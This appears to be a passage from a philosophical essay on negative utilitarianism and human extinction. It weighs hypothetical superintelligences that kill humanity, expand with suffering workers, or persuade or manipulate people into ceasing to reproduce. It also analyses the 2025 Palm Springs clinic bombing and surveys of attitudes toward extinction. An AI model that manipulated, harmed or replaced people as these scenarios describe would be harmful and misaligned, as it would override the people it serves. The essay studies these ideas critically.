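Knutsson and Tomasik assume that a system able to kill everyone would probably go on to expand. The usual reason is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will share some intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a system trying to prove theorems could both use the resources of another solar system.

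Torres uses the thesis to set up an extinction scenario but is sceptical of the case for AI doom and cites several of its critics. Tomasik calls the paperclip maximiser "almost certainly too simplistic", because it isn't obvious that an uncontrolled AI would be a single agent with one sharply defined goal. A goal could also be local, or something the system could finish.

Metzinger's machine is an exception to the thesis. He says a fully rational superintelligence would have no trouble ending its own existence if it saw good reason to. After the last human died, it could switch itself off, and nothing would spread from Earth. It might also set out to end suffering on other planets, as Hartmann hoped intelligent beings would. The argument from expansion therefore applies to indifferent machines and to compassionate ones that go wrong, but not to one that competently minimises suffering.

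The argument also depends on whether machines can suffer. Tomasik thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that an agent far more intelligent than us was conscious in a way that matters morally. If worker robots avoid danger in ways similar to animals, he finds it plausible that they would feel something like stress or fear. They might even be distressed when they fail at their tasks.

But Tomasik also takes seriously the possibility that most of the work in a running paperclip factory would be too routine to need conscious workers. He quotes Schneider (2016), who observes that humans need consciousness mainly for new tasks that require attention. A superintelligence that had already mastered everything might be more efficient without consciousness, much as an experienced driver follows a familiar road without thinking. Tomasik adds that a human-controlled future might contain much more sentience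 than one full of paperclips, because people value varied experiences.

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) explain how a system indifferent to suffering could still create it. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, so a system might build workers that feel pain if that was the most efficient way to control them. Humans also evolved empathy, but a superintelligence with no rivals might have no use for it. Its workers might also lack pleasures to make up for their pain. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear makes us flee, while positive ones encourage play and help an individual build skills and friendships. Positive emotions might therefore be of little use in workers built to obey.

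They call the requirements for consciousness and suffering a "major question mark". If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent system could create huge numbers of sufferers by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as Metzinger believes, there would be fewer. Metzinger has nonetheless argued for many years that we shouldn't even risk creating artificial consciousness, because a conscious system could be copied many times, and each copy might experience its own existence as bad.

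The possible number of machine minds is so large that even an unlikely form of machine suffering could matter. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a billion of them suffered terribly, that would be 10^16 sufferers, more than a million times the number of people alive today. A negative utilitarian who thinks machines probably can't suffer would still have reason to fear an AI that expands. DiGiovanni used similar reasoning about spreading wildlife, and people who distrust arguments from tiny probabilities of enormous harm will distrust it here too.

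But the argument would fail if machines certainly couldn't suffer. An indifferent AI that killed every human and animal would then leave a world without suffering, which strong negative utilitarianism would rank above ours. So whether an AI that ended humanity would reduce suffering depends on its goals and on whether machines can suffer, an unsolved problem about consciousness.

### How pro-extinctionists would judge extinction by superintelligence

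Some people who would prefer an empty world judge an act by more than how much suffering it leaves. Torres considers two ways a superintelligence might end humanity. In one, it kills everyone violently. In the other, it persuades everyone that Benatar's asymmetry is true, people freely stop having children, and the species dies out over about 120 years. Torres thinks the second is unlikely but possible, and compares how three groups would judge the two scenarios. Equivalence theorists think extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. Further-loss theorists think being extinct is also bad, because of the happiness, art or knowledge that would otherwise have existed.

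| View | People are persuaded to have no children | The system kills everyone | After the last death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Nothing bad about it | Extremely bad | Gets no worse |
| Further loss | Still a great tragedy | Extremely bad | Gets much worse |
| Pro-extinctionist | Very good | Very bad, and we should try to prevent it | Gets better |

If the killing were instant and painless, an equivalence theorist's verdict might depend on whether death harms the person who dies. If it were slow, people would know that everyone they loved was about to die and that nobody would come after them. Torres thinks this knowledge could cause a kind of despair that ordinary catastrophes don't.

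Most pro-extinctionists would therefore condemn a violent superintelligence. According to Torres, they would still think the world better afterwards, because human misery and human damage to the environment would stop. But in Torres's violent scenario, the system then uses the atoms of our bodies for its final goals. If pursuing those goals creates new beings that suffer, a pro-extinctionist who cares about suffering has no reason to think the world better after the last human dies. An environmentalist may not think it better either if the machine covers the planet with factories.

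Their approval of persuasion also needs a qualification. Torres gives the superintelligence a "superpower" of "social manipulation", but stipulates that it offers people genuinely good arguments and doesn't coerce them. People facing it might not be able to tell a good argument from skilful manipulation. If it manipulated them, they wouldn't have chosen freely, so someone like Benatar, who wants people to decide for themselves, should object even though nobody was killed.

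### People who hope for happier successors

Others would welcome an end to humanity because they expect something better to follow. Torbjörn Tännsjö described this prospect in a 2016 Swedish newspaper article, and Knutsson translates a long passage from it. Tännsjö thinks individual death is useful because it makes room for new generations who see the world with fresh eyes. If we could replace humans with beings who are wiser, more peaceful and more innovative, live far better lives, and are better at dealing with threats to their existence, he thinks it clear that we should step down in their favour. He guesses that genetically improved beings will come first and artificial intelligences later, and he imagines a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot".

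Knutsson suggests that Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind. He also observes that a negative utilitarian could use the same rhetoric, asking why we shouldn't step down to spare future victims of torture from ever existing, since technology may make torture far worse.

The philosopher Eric Dietrich also welcomed our replacement. In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), he argued that we should build intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction, and that nothing better could happen to us or to other life on Earth.

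Some people who share these hopes wouldn't call the end of our species human extinction. Torres points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count any descendants with at least our moral status as human, even if they aren't biological. By such definitions, an AI could kill every member of our species without ending "humanity". So two people may agree that we must prevent human extinction even though one of them is working to replace *Homo sapiens*.

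A strong negative utilitarian, who wants an end to suffering, would rank the possible results of an AI takeover very differently from a classical utilitarian who hopes happy machines will succeed humanity. The table compares their rankings, leaving aside how people die.

| What the AI does once humans and animals are gone | Strong negative utilitarian | Classical utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off | Best outcome | A great loss if the future would have been good |
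| Expands with machines that feel nothing | Equally good | An equally great loss |
| Expands with mostly happy minds, a few of which suffer | Bad, and probably worse than human survival on Earth | Best outcome |
| Expands with mostly miserable minds | Worst outcome | Worst outcome |

A classical utilitarian has a stronger reason than a negative utilitarian to side with an AI that succeeds in creating happy minds. She thinks every new star it reaches adds value, and far more value is at stake than on Earth alone. A negative utilitarian can gain at most the absence of suffering, which expansion can only put at risk. He has a comparable reason to side with an AI only if it is like Metzinger's, and he would have to trust it not to expand for any other purpose.

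A machine with classical utilitarian values wouldn't serve the negative utilitarian's aim either. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. A classical utilitarian superintelligence acting on this estimate might use workers that suffer if designing painless ones would take longer.

The classical utilitarian's stronger reason applies only to an AI whose goals she has good grounds to trust. An indifferent system that filled the galaxy with unconscious machinery would leave no happiness in it, so she has as much reason as anyone to oppose that. Knutsson finds it plausible that a careful, peaceful approach to AGI would be best by her standards, since a failure could prevent vast amounts of happiness or create vast suffering.

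Even a successful AI needn't replace us. Classical utilitarians would rather add happy beings than replace anyone, and space has room for many happy machines. Knutsson lists reasons why an AGI with such values might kill us anyway, such as to take our resources and expand faster, or to keep us from interfering. But these reasons depend on the AGI being in a hurry or in conflict with us, and someone who only wants happy machines to exist has little to gain from helping it kill the people already here.

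## Whether sincere reasoning leads people to act

### Torres's warning

In *Who would destroy the world?*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres (2016) wrote that negative utilitarians "could emerge as a threat to human survival" as powerful weapons came within reach of small groups and individuals. Most terrorists need humanity to go on existing in order to achieve their goals, which gives them a reason for restraint that negative utilitarians lack. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have won back Northern Ireland by wiping out the human race.

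Torres's only evidence in the article is R. N. Smart's 1958 paper. Torres names no negative utilitarian who had attacked or threatened anyone. Smart's argument about what the theory implies is poor evidence of how its believers behave, especially since many of them think it forbids any real attempt to end the world.

Four months earlier, Torres had published a longer, peer-reviewed paper on the same subject, *Agential Risks* (2016). It lists five kinds of agent that might deliberately cause a global catastrophe: superintelligent machines, individuals with private grudges, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres says the list isn't exhaustive, but the paper mentions neither negative utilitarians nor Smart. Its nearest thing to a world-exploder is a machine that is told to eliminate human sadness and does so by eliminating humans. Torres also points out that anyone who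 wanted true extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead, and reports that no notable group has combined the two.

For most of the human types in the paper, Torres describes a real attacker and asks whether he would have pressed a "doomsday button". James Lee, for example, took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and demanded that people stop having babies, whom he regarded as future pollution. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. This is a guess about a dead man, but Torres offers no comparable real person for negative utilitarianism in either text.

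Later writing has not supplied the missing evidence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which more and more people want to destroy humanity, some of them to end what they see as an endless cycle of unhappiness, but it gives no data to support this scenario. Its historical example of a group that openly favours extinction is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which rejects violence and coercion, as Torres notes in *Agential Risks*.

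Torres has a good reason to take even a very rare motive seriously. Suppose 500 people in a population of ten billion have access to a doomsday button, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them presses it in a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, which is over 99 per cent. Torres's example concerns accidents, but the same arithmetic applies to deliberate acts. If the means ever became that common, the risk could be high even if nearly all negative utilitarians were harmless.

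### The bombing in Palm Springs

The nearest thing to a real case came nine years later. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people and killing himself.

The FBI treated the attack as terrorism. The day after the attack, Akil Davis, the head of the FBI's Los Angeles office, said that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations" and had deliberately targeted the clinic (Hernandez, 2025, *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*). Investigators also believed that he had tried to broadcast the attack live. By 21 May, an FBI spokesperson had said that investigators believed antinatalism had motivated him (The Washington Times, 2025).

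The fullest official statement is the Department of Justice's press release of 4 June, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges*. It cites an affidavit that attributes the attack to a "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which holds that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. The phrase "anti-pro-life" is easy to misread. Bartkus wrote angrily about "pro-lifers", but The Washington Times reports that he never mentioned abortion and did not seem to mean people who oppose it.

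In a passage from his website quoted by Public Seminar (2025), Bartkus describes himself and a close friend who had recently died as negative utilitarians, vegans and antinatalists. In his written statement he called himself a promortalist. He also looked forward to ending all life on the planet, but only once efilism had won the argument, according to a quotation in The Intercept. So he wanted extinction eventually, but the bombing wasn't an attempt to cause it. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) separates the aims of dangerous agents from their motives for this sort of reason, and lists human extinction as only one of four possible aims.

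No court has tested the official account of Bartkus's motives. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington State, with giving material support to terrorists by sending Bartkus supplies for the attack. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*, report that the two men met in online antinatalist forums, where Park seems to have posted for nearly a decade. In 2016 he wrote about recruiting people to the movement. In March 2025 he asked whether anyone near him wanted to organise protests or meetings, and nobody replied publicly. Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide* reports that he was later indicted for malicious destruction of property. Park died in custody on 24 June 2025, before any trial, so the charges against him remain allegations. Reuters reports that the medical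 examiner ruled his death a suicide.

### Conviction and despair

Bartkus gave moral reasons for what he did. He recorded a half-hour explanation and argued with imagined critics in it. He attacked a fertility clinic, a target that makes sense only in light of his beliefs, since someone who was merely angry at the world would have had no particular reason to choose it. He thought his position was simple ethics that others were too stupid or too dishonest to accept.

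But there are also many signs of despair. He said he was angry that he existed. He wrote that his friend's suicide had put him "over the edge", and that they had both expected that if one of them died, the other would soon follow. The New Republic's *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing* adds that he had long had suicidal thoughts and did not expect to live beyond his twenties. He said on his website that he had borderline personality disorder, though very few people with that diagnosis attack anyone. His father told reporters that his son had burned down the family's house at age nine. The Los Angeles Times (2025) describes family acrimony and a keen interest in explosives in the years before the attack.

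The timeline makes it hard to attribute the bombing entirely to grief. The friend died about a month before it, but prosecutors allege that Park stayed with Bartkus in January and February and that the two experimented with explosives then. If so, her death may have determined when he acted, but it wasn't what first led him toward an attack. But he was already interested in explosives, and the experiments don't prove that he had decided on an attack by then. Officials also disagreed about whether he meant to die. The Department of Justice called it a suicide bombing, while Ding and colleagues reported the same day that investigators had not said whether he did.

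If the allegations against Park are true, his role is some evidence that he acted from sincere belief. Relatives told investigators that he had made promortalist statements since high school, and the loss of Bartkus's friend wasn't what led him to start helping Bartkus. Park's death is harder to interpret, because a man facing up to fifteen years in prison may despair for reasons unrelated to philosophy.

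Analysts have had trouble classifying the bombing. In *Killing for Nothing*, an analysis for the website Lawfare, Baumgartner (2025) places it in a category called "nihilistic violent extremism". The category also includes No Lives Matter, an online movement that glorifies mass killers and, in Baumgartner's account, rejects morality altogether. Yet Baumgartner also says that efilism isn't nihilistic, citing the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino's point that efilists believe in a moral duty to end sentient life because this would end suffering, whereas nihilists deny that there are such duties. The category may still be useful to the police, who have to watch the same parts of the internet for both. But it is misleading as an explanation of why Bartkus acted, as is the FBI's phrase about nihilistic ideations, because he thought that something mattered a great deal.

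Public Seminar takes the moral philosophy more seriously. It calls the attack rash and attributes it partly to grief and partly to conviction, which it argues worked together through isolation. As Bartkus adopted increasingly unusual beliefs, he found fewer people who shared them. He concluded that those who disagreed were dishonest and that someone was censoring him online. A person who thinks this way stops trying to persuade people, because he believes they can only be "overcome". This is a plausible account of how someone could go from an argument to a bombing that the argument never recommends. Benatar and Häyry also hold beliefs that most people find appalling, but they keep writing papers to persuade those people.

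The Public Seminar article compares Bartkus with the "Zizians", a small group around Ziz LaSota that broke away from the San Francisco Bay Area rationalist community. It links members of the group to three homicides. The Zizians too seem to have felt alone with their values, but they said they wanted to protect all sentient life from AI, which is close to the opposite of wanting sentient life to end. The comparison supports a point about isolated people with absolute convictions, but not one about negative utilitarianism in particular. The article is less convincing when it finds the same "paranoid style" in academic antinatalism on the grounds that Häyry and Amanda Sukenick describe the idea's history as one of repeated suppression. People can believe that opponents have suppressed an idea without believing that those opponents must be overcome by force.

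The New Republic blames social conditions, including the cost of living, political disillusionment and climate change, and cites a study finding that 60 per cent of Americans cannot afford a minimal quality of life. These conditions may help explain why bleak ideas spread, but they affect too many people to explain why one man bombed a clinic. The psychotherapist Daren Banarse told The Washington Times that "philosophy alone rarely drives such violence", and pointed to a combination of isolation, distress and online encouragement. His explanation fits the facts best. Bartkus's beliefs explain why he chose his target and felt justified, while his grief and wish to die probably explain much of the rest.

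The attack was very badly reasoned as an application of negative utilitarianism. It injured four people and is not known to have prevented any births. Fourteen embryos were developing in the clinic's incubators at the time, and the Los Angeles Times reports that eight of them reached the next stage normally. The director promised to rebuild. The bombing also led Reddit to ban its efilism forum, one of the movement's main meeting places. The attack left people alive and suffering, which Torres had expected a negative utilitarian to avoid. Bartkus's main complaint was that he had been brought into existence without his consent. That isn't a utilitarian argument, and it is inconsistent with hurting people without theirs.

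Bartkus may still have been sincere, since people can reason badly from beliefs they really hold. But his case is limited evidence about Smart's argument, because he did not calculate that an attack would minimise suffering and then carry it out. He held several doctrines, including negative utilitarianism, and it is impossible to tell how much difference that one made.

A single case also can't establish how dangerous such beliefs are. Truthdig estimated that there may be a few hundred efilists. One bomber among a few hundred people, or two if Park was guilty, would be a far higher rate of terrorism than in the general population, and defenders of efilism shouldn't dismiss this. But the estimate is rough, and people who already want to die may be especially likely to adopt a philosophy that supports that wish. A high rate of violence among efilists could then come from the kind of people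 the doctrine attracts, even if the doctrine made nobody more violent.

The other well-known attacker with antinatalist views is Adam Lanza, who killed his mother and then murdered 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. He left a recording called "My Antinatalism", and Bartkus linked to his work. But Lanza also spoke of an immense hatred of culture, and repeatedly returned to childhood, control and violence. His case is a poor example of killing out of compassion because his antinatalism existed alongside murderous hatred.

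### Condemnation from people with similar views

The day after the bombing, the efilist YouTuber known as Inmendham, whose videos Bartkus had recommended, posted a video denouncing it. The Intercept quotes him as blaming lonely or despondent people with "low investment in their existence". He had an obvious interest in blaming something other than his own teaching. His explanation is also awkward for efilists, because a doctrine that says no one has a sound reason to exist is likely to appeal to these people, and gives them no reason to invest more in their existence.

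In his essay responding to the bombing, Benatar condemned such violence on firmer grounds, appealing to the interests and rights of the people killed. Häyry opposed involuntary extinction before the attack, so he can't have adopted that position to limit the damage from it.

Tomasik, DiGiovanni and the anonymous supporters who wrote the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* are mainly concerned with reducing suffering, and all advise against trying to bring about extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering warns only against concluding prematurely that extinction would be desirable.

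These statements are good evidence that prominent people who hold such views do not want anyone to act as Smart's ruler does, but weaker evidence about what their readers want. Much of the advice rests on the benefits of cooperating with people who have other values. That argument is least likely to persuade someone like Bartkus, who had decided that nearly everyone else was stupid or dishonest. Benatar's objection doesn't depend on the benefits of cooperation, but it can't persuade a strict negative utilitarian, who recognises no right to life.

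The response that received the most local attention came from the clinic's owner, Maher Abdallah, who offered to pay for Bartkus's funeral. A year later, he explained in NBC Palm Springs' *Palm Springs IVF Clinic Owner Reflects on Forgiveness* (2026) that he saw Bartkus's father as a fellow victim who had lost a son.

### How ordinary people judge human extinction

Far more people might welcome the end of humanity than would ever try to bring it about. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports the first studies of the public's moral judgments about human extinction. Of 183 Americans, 78 per cent said that extinction would be bad. The only other option was "not bad", so the remaining 22 per cent include anyone who thought it neutral. Participants felt strongly that extinction needs to be prevented, with an average rating of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

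The researchers then asked larger samples to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order from best to worst. These participants also said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the difference between the second and third think that extinction is uniquely bad, because it adds fewer deaths but ends humanity's future. Other participants saw altered versions of the question.

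| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| People die, but survivors would eventually reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

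*Share of those giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad. The British sample had 1,251 people in all, the American 855 and the Oxford sample 196.*

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think first of the victims, and consider the lost future only when something draws their attention to it. The utopia version suggests that this isn't negative utilitarian thinking, despite the resemblance, because most participants saw a very great loss in a happy future that never came about, where a strong negative utilitarian would see none. The infertility version separates extinction from killing, as Benatar does, but imperfectly, because people who become infertile haven't chosen to die out, and many would think they had been seriously harmed.

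On the preliminary question, only 66 per cent of the Oxford students ranked the three outcomes in the expected order when people simply died, compared with 85 per cent when survivors would reach a utopia. Some of the others may have thought the world would be better with fewer people or none, unless the future was going to be very good. But a student could give an unexpected order without putting extinction first, and the two groups had only 99 and 97 students.

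A later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), asked participants recruited online in the United States and China how they would judge the outcome if humans went extinct within the next hundred years. Participants could answer that it would be good.

| Sample | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
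| United States, 185 people | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 143 people | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, 251 people | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

About 42 of 579 people chose "good". With numbers this small, the true figure for the population behind the first American sample could easily be anywhere from 4 to 11 per cent, even if the sample was representative, and a handful of careless answers would noticeably change the result. Still, the three results are similar. If they are roughly right, only a minority of people think human extinction would be a good outcome, but the view is not extremely rare.

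It is much less clear what these people meant. Most participants assumed that extinction would come through a catastrophe involving great suffering, so those who called the outcome good may have been thinking of the world afterwards, not how it came about. Others may have had wildlife or the climate in mind. A similar ambiguity came up when Torres invited philosophers to take a survey of about fifty questions on extinction. A commenter on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* pointed out that "a world without humanity would be good" could mean that it would be good in itself, or only that it would be better than one with people.

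Few of them are likely to be strict negative utilitarians. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found that participants generally considered it good to create new happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. A strong negative utilitarian would agree only that creating unhappy people is bad. Participants also cared about average welfare. They even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised its average, which no negative utilitarian who adds up suffering could accept. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for higher total welfare.

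People's answers also depend heavily on how they are asked. In Coleman and colleagues' larger American sample, 66 per cent called extinction bad when they could also choose "good" or "neither", but 74 per cent rated it above the midpoint on a 1-to-7 scale of badness. In the first American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when people in the larger sample ranked reducing that risk against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind law and order and ahead of transport. Schubert (2019), in a blog post about the earlier study, acknowledged that the public's views on extinction may be fairly unstable. Many participants had probably never considered the question.

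Neither study asked participants whether they would cause extinction or help someone or something else to do it. Calling an outcome good is very different from choosing it, as most pro-extinctionists insist. Surveys of this size are also too small to detect the people Torres worries about. The 500 people in Torres's example amount to one person in twenty million, so a survey would need about twenty million participants to include one of them on average, and that person would have good reason to lie.
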